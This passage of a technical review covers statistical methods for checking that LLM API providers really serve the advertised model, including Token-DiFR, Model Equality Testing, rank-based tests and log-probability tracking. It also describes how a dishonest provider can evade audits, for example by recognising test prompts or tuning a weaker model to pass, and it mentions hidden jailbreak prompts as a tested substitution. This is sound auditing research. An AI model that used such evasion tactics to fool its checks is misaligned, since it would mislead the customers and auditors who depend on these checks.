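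(0.98 / 0.06)² ≈ 267 for cross-entropy, and (0.21 / 0.04)² ≈ 28 for Token-DiFR

By this rough calculation, cross-entropy needs nine or ten times as many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put the factor at five to ten for faults such as quantization. Cross-entropy also depends on the subject of the text. A list of consecutive numbers has a much lower average cross-entropy than a list of random ones, even if both come from the right model, so the test prompts have to resemble those used for calibration. But cross-entropy is better at detecting a wrong temperature, which directly raises the average. It detected the temperature of 1.1 that Token-DiFR missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

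Checking the average cross-entropy is much weaker against deliberate cheating, because a great many texts have the right average. At 0.5 nats per token, a typical 500-token answer has a probability of about e⁻²⁵⁰, so the model could have written about 10¹⁰⁸ comparable answers. With the sampling seed fixed, only one of these is possible, apart from differences due to rounding. In one experiment, a provider with a substituted configuration adjusted its temperature so that the average cross-entropy looked normal. Detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

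The collapse on Llama-3.1-8B may be partly due to the scoring rule. Karvonen and colleagues treat only unusually high values as suspicious, but with 4-bit weights the adjustment overshot, bringing the average down to 0.46, below the 0.50 for honest runs. A test that also flagged low values might have detected this. But on Qwen3-8B the adjusted average was 0.37 and the honest average was 0.38, so such a test would have very little difference to detect.

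*API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with the temperature problem by treating the temperature as unknown. For each answer it compares the actual surprise of the tokens, s, with the surprise H that the model would expect on average at that position, and divides by the standard deviation:

z(T) = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ σ²)

It then finds the temperature T at which the batch's scores sum to roughly zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. Unusual sampling settings shift all the answers together, so fitting the temperature removes most of their effect. An answer from a different model tends to stand out individually.

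The test used 26 live services that appeared honest based on their documentation and a short probe. They served two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. At most 6.9% of simulated audits of any one service raised a false alarm. When a substitute model wrote about 10% of the 200 answers, the method flagged at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 settings. Counting answers with high cross-entropy, without fitting the temperature, flagged at most 13% of audits in the four main settings. The full method flagged only 7% of audits even when an older release of the same Qwen model, served by its developer with default settings, wrote a quarter of the answers.

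*API-TAIL* is a narrower test than Token-DiFR. It is designed to accept 8-bit weights and a wide range of sampling settings as honest, so a pass doesn't show which precision or temperature the provider used.

### What the provider has to make available

To use Token-DiFR at ordinary temperatures, the verifier needs the public weights, the exact sampling procedure and a seed the customer can set for each request. vLLM accepts a seed as a standard setting, and its sampling code is public.

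Some other programs, such as Ollama and Hugging Face's library, sample with the inverse probability transform (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*). This method draws a single random number u between 0 and 1, adds up the token probabilities in vocabulary order, and picks the first token at which the running total exceeds u. In the three-token example, the totals are 0.574, 0.922 and 1, so u = 0.60 gives "blue". The same seed leads to different tokens than under Gumbel-Max, and the gap between logits no longer measures how close a token came to being chosen. For this case, Karvonen and colleagues propose a score based on how likely u is to land in the claimed token's interval after a small error is added to it.

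The provider and verifier must also stay at the same position in the random sequence. Rinberg and colleagues describe a random generator that takes the seed and a counter as inputs. If an honest provider's software uses one extra random number, every later draw comes from the wrong place in the sequence, and the answer looks as if the provider had used the wrong seed. The verifier would flag the provider within a few hundred tokens.

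Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend that providers of open-weight models agree on one sampling procedure. The core sampling code is usually a few dozen lines, and sampling takes little of a server's time, so adopting a standard would take providers little work or compute. They could also offer a standard sampling mode alongside their own.

A customer who keeps the prompt, the seed and the answer can check any request long afterwards, without further work by the provider. Since any request might be checked, the provider can't treat test prompts differently. A customer could check just a small random sample to find a fault that affects all answers.

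### Spot checks at temperature zero

At temperature zero the noise term disappears. The provider should return the token with the highest logit, and the score is the gap between that logit and the claimed token's. The verifier doesn't need a seed, so anyone with a reference model can check a provider that doesn't cooperate. The verifier still needs a tolerance for rounding.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this in November 2025 on five companies that served Llama-3.1-8B. They sent each one 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens, and compared the average scores with those of four versions they ran on their own machines: bf16, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache and 4-bit weights. Groq scored between the bf16 version and the one with the 8-bit cache, which fits its advertised near-bf16 service. SiliconFlow scored close to the 8-bit version, as advertised.

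Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Karvonen and colleagues don't explain Hyperbolic's score. They stress that a high score shows a different effective configuration and doesn't establish that the service is worse.

*token-difr*, a software package based on the method, lets customers run such checks without a GPU. It collects answers from one provider at temperature zero and sends them to a second provider, Fireworks by default, which returns the probability of each token in them. A check with 100 prompts and 200 tokens per answer typically costs less than two cents. The customer must trust Fireworks, and the package's documentation suggests comparing Fireworks with the developer's own service or with saved output from a local copy.

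With 20,000 tokens, the share of matching tokens varies by only about 0.1 percentage points between runs, but this precision is of limited use because harmless causes have larger effects. Most providers return text instead of tokens, and the verifier may split the text into tokens differently from the model. According to the documentation, this lowers the share by 1 to 3 points, the same as 8-bit weights do. A different prompt format lowers it by 1 to 5 points, a different system prompt by 5 to 20, and a different model by 20 or more. The check can expose a crude substitution at almost no cost, but it can't identify the cause of a small drop.

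Temperature zero is also unavailable on some services. Moonshot AI enforces a temperature of 1.0 in the thinking mode of its own service. The survey for *API-TAIL* set aside ten services for one of three reasons: they ignored the requested temperature, openly added a system prompt or used 4-bit-class weights.

Even where a temperature-zero check is available, passing it verifies little of what most customers use. It tests only which token has the highest logit, so it can't detect faults in the temperature, the filters or the random draw. Temperature-zero checks are good at finding honest mistakes, such as a wrong prompt template. But the provider can see the temperature in each request, so it could run the claimed model whenever the temperature is zero and a cheaper one the rest of the time, and still pass every check.

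### When a second model drafts the text

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks them. The random numbers also determine whether each draft token is accepted, so the same seed produces different text than it would with ordinary sampling. A verifier who replayed the answer as if the large model had sampled alone would probably flag an honest provider.

Karvonen and colleagues propose a procedure for the original form of speculative decoding, though they haven't tested it. The provider records how each token arose:

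- the large model accepted it from the draft;
- the large model rejected the draft token and drew a replacement, from a distribution proportional to max(q − p, 0), where q is its own probability and p the small model's;
- the large model accepted the whole draft and added one more token.

The verifier replays the text through both models and calculates how likely each token was, given the record and the seed. This takes little more compute than an ordinary replay because the draft model is small. However, the provider supplies the record, and nobody has measured how much freedom a false record would give it.

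The paper explains that it left out the experiment because version 0.10 of vLLM didn't support speculative decoding. That limitation no longer applies. In August 2026, vLLM (2026) described several types of draft model, some of which take activations from the large model as input. For those, the verifier would also have to reproduce the activations, including their rounding errors. In another post, vLLM (2026) explains that checking draft tokens adds almost no overhead for a single request but competes with other customers' work in a batch of 256. Its software can therefore vary how much of a draft it checks at each step, and the provider's record would have to include how much was checked each time.

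A different form of speculative decoding would remove the need for the record. In *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024), the small and large models use the same Gumbel noise, so they often pick the same token, and the final text is always what the large model would have picked alone. In the experiment, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters gave the same answer to a test question whether the draft came from the 9-billion version, the 2-billion version or no draft model was used, whereas the standard method gave three different answers. Token-DiFR should work without changes on such text, and the verifier wouldn't need the draft model.

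Sharing the noise is somewhat slower than the standard method, which already makes the two models agree as often as possible. Methods that draft several continuations at once also require a choice about whether the text can depend on the drafts. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) allows this dependence in its main version, because removing it completely would tie the large model to drafts it had already rejected. With the main version, a verifier would again need to know the drafts.

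## What can a customer with a trusted copy learn from the answers alone?

Some providers offer neither fingerprints nor a seed, and some don't allow temperature zero, but all of them return answers. A customer who has a reference model, or hires an auditor who has one, can send the same prompts to the provider and the reference model and compare the answers. Individual answers will differ because both sides sample at random, so the verifier has to check whether the provider gives each possible answer as often as the reference model does.

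Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The test computes a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two distributions are the same. The verifier flags the provider if p falls below a level fixed in advance, often 5%, which is also the intended false-alarm rate. The test's power is the share of substitutions it flags, so a test with a power of 0.8 misses one in five.

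### Comparing two sets of answers

The best-known test comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. Counting how often each complete answer occurs would be useless, because long answers almost never repeat. Their method counts partial agreement instead. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, the Hamming kernel is the number of positions at which both have the same token:

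k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y′ᵢ]

If the two sources have the same distribution, a provider's answer should agree with a reference answer about as much as two reference answers agree with each other. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the departure from this:

MMD = (average k within the reference answers) + (average k within the provider's answers) − 2 × (average k between the two sets)

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with "the red fox", "the red dog" and "the big fox", and the provider returns "a red cat", "a big cat" and "a big dog". The three pairs of reference answers agree at 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3. The provider's three pairs also average 5/3. The nine mixed pairs agree at five positions in total, an average of 5/9. The MMD is 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 5/9, or about 2.2.

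To find out whether an MMD of 2.2 is large, the verifier can use a permutation test. It pools all six answers and computes the MMD for each of the ten ways to split them into two groups of three. If the source of an answer makes no difference, the original split's MMD should be typical of the ten. Here it is the highest, and the next highest is 1.1, so p is 1/10. With six answers, p can't be lower than that, however different the models are. With four answers from each side there are 35 splits, and p could be as low as 0.03.

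The Hamming kernel has a blind spot. With unlimited samples, the MMD for a prompt equals

Σᵢ Σᵥ (pᵢ(v) − qᵢ(v))²

where pᵢ(v) and qᵢ(v) are the probabilities that the reference model and the provider put token v at position i. The formula treats each position separately and ignores combinations. If one model answers "red fox" or "blue dog" with equal probability, and another answers "red dog" or "blue fox", their MMD is zero although they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel can't separate all distributions, and justify it by how well it works on the changes that providers are likely to make.

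### What Model Equality Testing detected

The main experiment used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short Wikipedia extract in one of five languages. Answers were up to 50 tokens long, at temperature 1. The reference was the full-precision version of one of five Llama and Mistral models. The substitutes were 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit (fp16) versions, and a watermarked version, which deliberately biases the choice of tokens so that the text can be recognised later. With ten answers per prompt from both the reference and the substitute, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power (the chance of detecting a substitute) was 77.4%.

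The test was much worse at detecting the fp16 version than the others, but this matters little because most customers would accept 16-bit weights as the real model. The test also detected light fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B more than half the time, after a single pass over 1,000 training examples. It did so even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

Getting ten answers to each of 25 prompts takes up to 12,500 tokens from the provider. Token-DiFR, which uses the sampling seed, needed about 1,000 tokens to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly on the hardest model it was tested on. The settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but testing without the seed clearly takes many more tokens.

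Many services return text without the tokens, so the verifier has to compare characters, which lowers the test's statistical power. In tests with 13 models, the method still detected every substitution except those within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. Replacing Llama-3.1 70B with Llama-3.1 8B would save a provider a lot of money, but it is harder to detect than a substitution between two models of similar size from different developers.

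In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) from nine companies, all serving Llama models. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and accepted an endpoint if it matched either the full-precision or the fp16 version. They repeated each test on ten samples and counted an endpoint as failing only if at least five of the ten tests failed. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, chance would explain less than one of these failures. Each test cost less than a dollar in fees, even at the most expensive endpoint.

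A failed test doesn't show why the answers differ from the reference model's. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. In the published samples, Perplexity's service was asked three times to continue a passage about a book of interviews and named the same publisher and year each time, while the reference model's answers varied. The service's answers were less random than they should have been, which suggests a more ordinary cause than a different model, such as a lower temperature than the customer requested.

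Nor does a pass show that nothing has changed. Only two of the companies disclosed optimisations that could affect the answers, and one of them, Together AI, disclosed quantization and passed every test. Either the tested endpoints used weights of full or 16-bit precision, or the test missed the difference. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

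*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three companies that resell access to other developers' models, using the official services as the reference. The test flagged one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on both mathematics and science questions. But the paper warns that passing the test doesn't prove that a reseller runs the claimed model, because the test compares output distributions only on the prompts that the verifier sampled.

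### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Model Equality Testing uses the reference model only as a second source of text. But a customer with the weights can also compute how probable the reference model finds any answer, and can generate as many reference answers as its hardware allows. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make use of both advantages. An audit has five steps:

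1. The verifier sends the provider 100 different prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. For every prompt, the reference model writes 100 answers of its own.
3. The verifier scores all the answers with the reference model.
4. For each prompt, it computes r, the share of the reference answers that score lower than the provider's answer, and breaks ties at random.
5. It tests whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

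At each position, the reference model ranks the tokens in its vocabulary by probability, with the most probable token at rank 1. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. For example, an answer whose four tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0.69)/4 = 0.45. Of the five scores that Zhu and colleagues compared, this one best separated a model from its altered versions.

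If the provider runs the claimed model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution as the 100 reference answers. It is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so r is uniform whatever the prompt. A substitute more often picks tokens that the reference model ranks low, which pushes r towards 1. Average cross-entropy depends on the subject of the text, but r avoids this problem because it compares each answer only with answers to the same prompt.

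The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the values are from an even spread. The verifier sorts the n values and compares the i-th smallest with the position it would have if they were spaced perfectly evenly:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

For four prompts, the ideal positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the provider's values are 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, each is off by 0.025, and ω² is 0.02. If the values are instead 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, ω² is 0.61. At the 5% level the test rejects above roughly 0.46, so it would flag the provider in the second case.

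Zhu and colleagues compared their rank test with Model Equality Testing, giving each test 100 answers of up to 30 tokens from the provider. They simulated providers that substituted another model on anywhere from none to all of their requests, and scored each test by its average power over these shares. A perfect test would score 1 and a useless one 0.05, its false-alarm rate. A test that caught every provider substituting on more than 40% of requests, and none substituting on less, would score 0.6. The table lists the rank test's score first.

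| Change | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.39 / 0.21 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt | not tested | 0.89–0.90 / 0.77–0.80 | 0.86–0.89 / 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests detect a jailbreak prompt, an instruction that gets a model to ignore its safety training, even when the provider adds it to only a modest share of requests. The rank test also outperformed the tests it was compared with when the provider replaced the whole model. It detected fine-tuning on 500 examples, harmless or harmful, within the first pass over them.

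Both tests do little better than chance against 8-bit weights. For Mistral and Gemma, the rank test's score of 0.05 is what false alarms alone would produce. Gao and colleagues found their test strong against 8-bit weights, but they had 250 longer answers at a higher temperature, compared them token by token, and assumed that the provider substituted every time. So 8-bit weights do change the answers, but 100 short answers are too few to detect the change. Results also depend on the subject, and on programming tasks the rank test's score for the 4-bit version of Gemma fell from 0.39 to 0.14.

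### Live services and a missing space

Zhu and colleagues then tested real services against a reference model running on an A6000 GPU. As a control, they ran the correct models on an A100. The table gives the share of 500 simulated audits in which each test flagged the source.

| Source of the answers | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, own A100 | 9% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Nebius | 96% | 94% |
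| Llama-3.2-3B, Novita | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, own A100 | 6% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B, HF Inference | 19% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B, own A100 | 6% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Nebius | 31% | 43% |

The two Llama services clearly differed from the reference. Zhu and colleagues count anything below 50%, including Gemma on Nebius, as no significant difference. That threshold is generous, because the rank test flagged Gemma on Nebius five times as often as the A100 running the claimed model. Zhu and colleagues don't establish what caused any of these differences.

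The 100% for Mistral was a false alarm. The service left out the space at the beginning of each answer, which moved every later character by one position, so the Hamming kernel found almost no agreement. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the figure fell to 21%. The missing space hardly affected the rank test.

At a 5% significance level, both tests should flag an honest provider in 5% of audits, but Model Equality Testing flagged two of the three honest A100 runs in 14% of audits. The cause may be the change of GPU or the way the simulated audits reused the same answers. Either way, a verifier can't rely on the nominal rate and has to measure false alarms on honest setups, as with fingerprints.

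### Classifiers, and asking the model its name

A verifier could also train a classifier on texts from the claimed model and from likely substitutes, then use it to predict which model wrote the provider's answers. Many models have enough verbal quirks for a classifier to identify them. But according to Zhu and colleagues, Cai and colleagues found that this approach fails to detect a quantized version of the claimed model.

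Gao and colleagues also found a swapped model easier to detect than a quantized one. A classifier learns a model's style, such as its favourite phrases and how it lays out an answer. Style comes from training, and storing the weights with fewer bits barely changes it. A two-sample test has some chance of detecting 4-bit weights where the classifier has almost none, because the test can add up small differences in frequency over hundreds of answers, while the classifier judges one answer at a time.

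Asking the model its name is even easier but less reliable. A model can reliably give its name only if its developer trained it to or the system prompt contains it. The genuine model may therefore answer wrongly, and a hidden system prompt can make a substitute give the right name. Even a true answer hardly helps, because the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a model have the same name. Zhu and colleagues cite Cai and colleagues' finding that such questions also miss changes in model size and version. The method can at most expose a careless provider that serves another company's model.

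### How many answers would a complete test need?

Model Equality Testing and the rank test each look for particular kinds of difference. A test that could find any difference would be far more expensive, and the total variation distance shows by how much. For two distributions P and Q over answers, it is

d = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance d is 0 if the two services' answer distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If a single answer is equally likely to come from either service, the best possible judge who knows both distributions will guess the wrong service in (1 − d)/2 of cases.

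*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of queries needed to estimate d to within ε. In each query, the verifier supplies the beginning of an answer and gets back either one sampled next token or the logits for all possible next tokens. n is the length of the answers in tokens, and K is the number of possible next tokens. The last column is for n = 500, K = 20 and ε = 0.1. All the figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

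| What the services return | Queries that suffice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | n²K/ε² | 500 million |
| Exact logits | n/ε² | 50,000 |

The bound for logits is tight, so no method can do substantially better. For sampled tokens, the best known lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by about a factor of n, so any method would still need at least around a million queries in the example.

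Logits make such a difference because they give the exact probability of a complete answer. The verifier draws an answer x from P, computes 1 − Q(x)/P(x), counts negative results as 0, and averages over many answers. The average converges to d. About 150 answers are enough to estimate d to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, however long the answers are. A customer with a trusted copy has exact probabilities for the reference model but only samples from the provider. In the error bound that Price and colleagues derive, each service contributes its own term, so knowing one perfectly does not reduce the error from the other.

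Most customers can't choose the beginning of an answer and request only the next token. If they get only whole answers, checking whether two distributions over n two-way choices are identical takes on the order of 2^(n/2) answers in the worst case. For 50 choices, that is roughly 33 million answers.

These are worst cases, in which the two distributions may differ anywhere. 250 answers can be enough because language models put most of their probability on a few tokens, and quantization or fine-tuning shifts many of those probabilities at once. But the worst case can also occur in practice. If a model behaves like the original except on a few rare prompts, no affordable number of random samples is likely to reveal the difference.

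### Honest services are not identical either

A test that found every difference would also flag a provider that ran the right weights on different serving software from the customer's. Price and colleagues ran the same weights of Qwen3-0.6B on two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and generated 512 stories of 500 tokens with each from one prompt. The total variation distance between the two programs was 0.586, so an ideal judge could tell from a single story which program had generated it about 79% of the time.

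This happens because a rounding error changes the probability of one token very little, but the probability of a story is the product of 500 token probabilities, so the small differences compound. About half of the distance came from the top-k filter, which allows only the 20 most likely tokens. Some stories contained a token that one program ranked in its top 20 and the other ranked just outside, so the whole story had a probability of zero under the second program.

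So an honest provider often doesn't have exactly the same distribution as the reference model, even though a two-sample test assumes it does. Honest providers usually pass anyway, because the tests are not sensitive enough to detect such small differences. A much more sensitive test, or the same test with many more answers, would need a tolerance to avoid flagging honest providers. For example, it could flag a provider only if its distance from the reference clearly exceeds the distance between two honest setups. Gao and colleagues made a small allowance of this kind when they accepted a match with either of two precisions.

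### Questions with few possible answers

A verifier can also reduce the number of queries by asking questions that have only a few possible answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The verifier repeats each question, counts the choices, and compares the counts with those from a trusted service. The verifier needs only text from that service, so the method also works for models whose weights are secret.

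An audit consists of five questions and 250 requests in all. Each question gives a p-value, and the Cauchy combination test merges the five into one by averaging

tan((½ − p)π)

and converting the average back into a p-value. The tangent becomes huge as p approaches 0, so a single revealing question can decide the result. If four questions give unremarkable values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the fifth gives 0.002, the combined value is 0.01.

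Miao and colleagues tested 16 models in all 240 pairings of a claimed model with a different substitute, and report high detection rates at the 5% level. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced, because the answers are so short and the verifier can store the reference counts. For some models, however, a minor change to the system prompt or the sampling settings caused a rejection even though the model was the same. A customer who was promised the bare model may be glad to learn of a hidden prompt, but the test doesn't distinguish a hidden prompt from a different model.

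### Substituting only some of the time

The results for Model Equality Testing and the short questions assume that the provider substitutes on every request. A provider that cheats on purpose can mix honest and substituted answers, and the loss of power is severe. If a share q of the answers comes from a substitute S and the rest from the claimed model P, the provider's distribution is (1 − q)P + qS. Its difference from P is

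P − [(1 − q)P + qS] = q(P − S)

The total variation distance therefore shrinks in proportion to q. The MMD adds up squared differences, so it shrinks in proportion to q². When q is 20%, only 4% of the signal is left, while the random variation from sampling is about as large as before. The verifier then needs about 1/q² = 25 times as many answers, or 6,250 instead of 250. The Cramér–von Mises statistic also adds up squares, so the rank test needs the same increase.

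As Price and colleagues note, Cai and colleagues found in experiments that Model Equality Testing is less effective against a provider that substitutes only part of the time. In the later version of their paper, Cai and colleagues conclude that tests on text need many queries and fail against subtle substitutions, and recommend trusted hardware instead.

Mixing in a substitute's answers does less to weaken tests that judge each answer individually, provided that those answers stand out. *API-TAIL*, which counts answers to which the reference model assigns unusually low probability, often detected a substitute that had written a tenth of the answers. But an 8-bit copy's answers don't stand out, and there is no cheap way to detect that kind of mixing from the text.

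If the verifier has reference data for the likely substitutes, it can also estimate q, the share of requests that a substitute answers. Suppose the claimed model picks 7 in 80% of cases when asked for a number, the substitute does so in 30%, and the provider in 65%. The provider's figure lies three tenths of the way from 80% to 30%, so the estimated share is 30%. Miao and colleagues make this estimate from all their questions and candidate models at once. In simulations, the estimates became more accurate with more requests. However, Miao and colleagues assume that the provider substitutes equally often on every type of request.

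### Recognising an audit

That assumption fails if the provider can tell an audit from ordinary use and runs the claimed model only for the audit. The statistics are then correct, but they describe only the audit. Both Cai et al. and Miao et al. say their tests don't remove this threat. Tests with conspicuous prompts are the most vulnerable. Model Equality Testing asks for about ten answers to the same prompt, and the short questions are each sent about 50 times.

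Zhu and colleagues designed the rank test partly in response to this. It sends each prompt only once, and the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, so their wording doesn't distinguish them from a customer's. This makes the test harder for a provider to recognize, though other features of the requests might still reveal it. Zhu and colleagues haven't tried the test against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

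A customer could also apply the rank test to answers received during normal work, though its inventors don't take it that far. The test needs only one answer per prompt, so this would work as long as the customer had recorded the prompts and settings. The provider would have no special audit prompts to recognise. The customer would still have to generate 100 reference answers for each prompt, and mixing would still weaken the test.

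Even test prompts that the provider can't recognise only show that the answers look right. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a provider can tune a weaker model to pass such tests.

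## What can be checked when the weights are secret?

Only the developer has the weights of models such as Claude or GPT, so no outsider can run a reference model. As Song explains in *FlashProve-Next* (2026), customers also lack the sampling seed and the full text the model read, which may include a hidden system prompt and hidden reasoning. Leaked weights therefore wouldn't be enough for a replay.

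An outsider can still check whether the service has changed by comparing its current outputs with earlier ones. If the provider resells another developer's model, the outsider can use the developer's official service as the reference. A cooperative provider can also publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights and later prove that its answers are consistent with them.

### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

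In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the single letter "x" at regular intervals, each time requesting one token of output and the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. The prompt doesn't have to relate to the suspected change, because fine-tuning or quantization alters nearly all the weights and so usually shifts the probabilities for any prompt. Longer prompts, up to 33 tokens, raised the AUC by only about 0.01.

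The log probabilities vary from one request to the next, mostly because the server processes each request in a different batch. The test therefore compares averages:

1. The verifier collects N responses from each of two periods (ten in the experiments).
2. It lists all the tokens that appear in any response. Services return only the top 5 to 20 candidates, so a token may be missing from some responses. The verifier then uses the lowest log probability in that response, because the missing token's can't be higher.
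3. For each token i, it computes the average log probability in each period, aᵢ and bᵢ.
4. It averages the absolute differences over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.
5. A permutation test shows whether S is larger than random splits of the same responses would give.

Suppose a token's log probability varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two averages, each over ten requests, then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(2/10), or about 0.022. A lasting shift of 0.07 would be hard to see in single responses, but it is about three times the standard deviation of the difference between averages.

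To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 1 to 512 examples, removed some of the weights, or added random noise to them. Log-probability tracking had an average AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. It detected full fine-tuning on a single example and the removal of one weight in a thousand. It was much worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less. They didn't test quantized versions, though quantization resembles adding random noise.

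A simpler method, which tracks a model's accuracy on 100 algebra questions, had an AUC of 0.878. Its confidence interval overlaps with that of log-probability tracking, so the main advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower price. At GPT-4.1 rates, asking the algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year, while sending the letter "x" once an hour would cost $0.14. A log-probability test needs ten new responses, so running a complete test every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

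The method works only on services that return log probabilities. On the marketplace OpenRouter, 164 of 710 endpoints did. Providers can also refuse such short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. This minimum would make each request about twelve times as expensive, but hourly requests would still cost less than two dollars a year.

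### Does honest noise defeat the test?

Cai and colleagues concluded that variation between honest runs in production defeats checks based on log probabilities. This seems to conflict with the finding of Chauvin and colleagues because the two papers make different comparisons. Cai and colleagues ask whether a provider runs the advertised model, so the provider's log probabilities have to match those of a reference model, which may run on different GPUs and software. Chauvin and colleagues compare a service's output with its own earlier output.

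The difference between two averages has three parts:

difference = m + h + e

Here m is the effect of a different model, h the effect of different hardware or software, and e the random variation between requests. Averaging over N responses shrinks e in proportion to 1/√N but does not change h, so an auditor with a reference model can't separate m from h this way. When a service is compared with itself, h is zero as long as the provider keeps the same hardware and software, so averaging removes most of the noise.

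If the provider moves the model to new GPUs, h is no longer zero and the test may flag the service. Chauvin and colleagues count this as a correct detection because they want to detect anything that changes the output, but it is a false alarm for an auditor checking whether the provider uses the right weights.

The laboratory results also depend on h being zero, since every version of a model ran on the same type of GPU with the same software. Live services may send successive requests to different machines. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months, they used a far less sensitive rule, reporting a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means a typical candidate's probability has changed by a factor of 2.7, so this rule would very probably miss fine-tuning on a single example.

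Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, but one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

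### Prompts where two tokens are nearly tied

Most services return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that requires only the first token of each answer. It searches for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied.

If the leading token's logit is ahead by g, and only two tokens matter, the model picks the leader with probability

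p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose the tokens are exactly tied and a change to the model moves g from 0 to 0.05. At temperature 1, p rises from 50% to 51.2%, and a verifier would need about 25,000 answers on each side to notice this reliably. At temperature 0.01, p rises to 99.3%, so a handful of answers is enough. But if the leader was ahead by 1 to begin with, the model picks it practically every time at temperature 0.01, both before and after the change, and the verifier learns nothing.

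Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for small changes to the model grows without limit in almost every case if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if they aren't.

Two logits should almost never be exactly equal, but rounding can make them so, and batching shifts them slightly. At temperature 0, identical requests can therefore get different answers when the prompt's most likely next tokens are nearly tied. This check relies on that variation, which occurs even when the provider is honest and complicates other checks.

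To find such prompts, the verifier sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that gave more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each and records how often each token appears. For each later check, it sends each of the five prompts three more times and computes the total variation distance between the new frequencies and the recorded ones.

If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers to a prompt will agree a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed, so the verifier averages over five prompts. On an unchanged service with evenly tied tokens, the average distance is about 0.25. It rises to 0.5 if every prompt now always gives the same one of its two tokens. The chance that an unchanged service reaches 0.5 by accident is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

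B3IT detected altered versions of nine models with an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. For fine-tuning on a single example, the AUC was 0.87. The best other text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. A complete hourly test costs about the same with B3IT as with log-probability tracking, because the $0.14 a year given for log-probability tracking covers only one request an hour, compared with 15 for B3IT.

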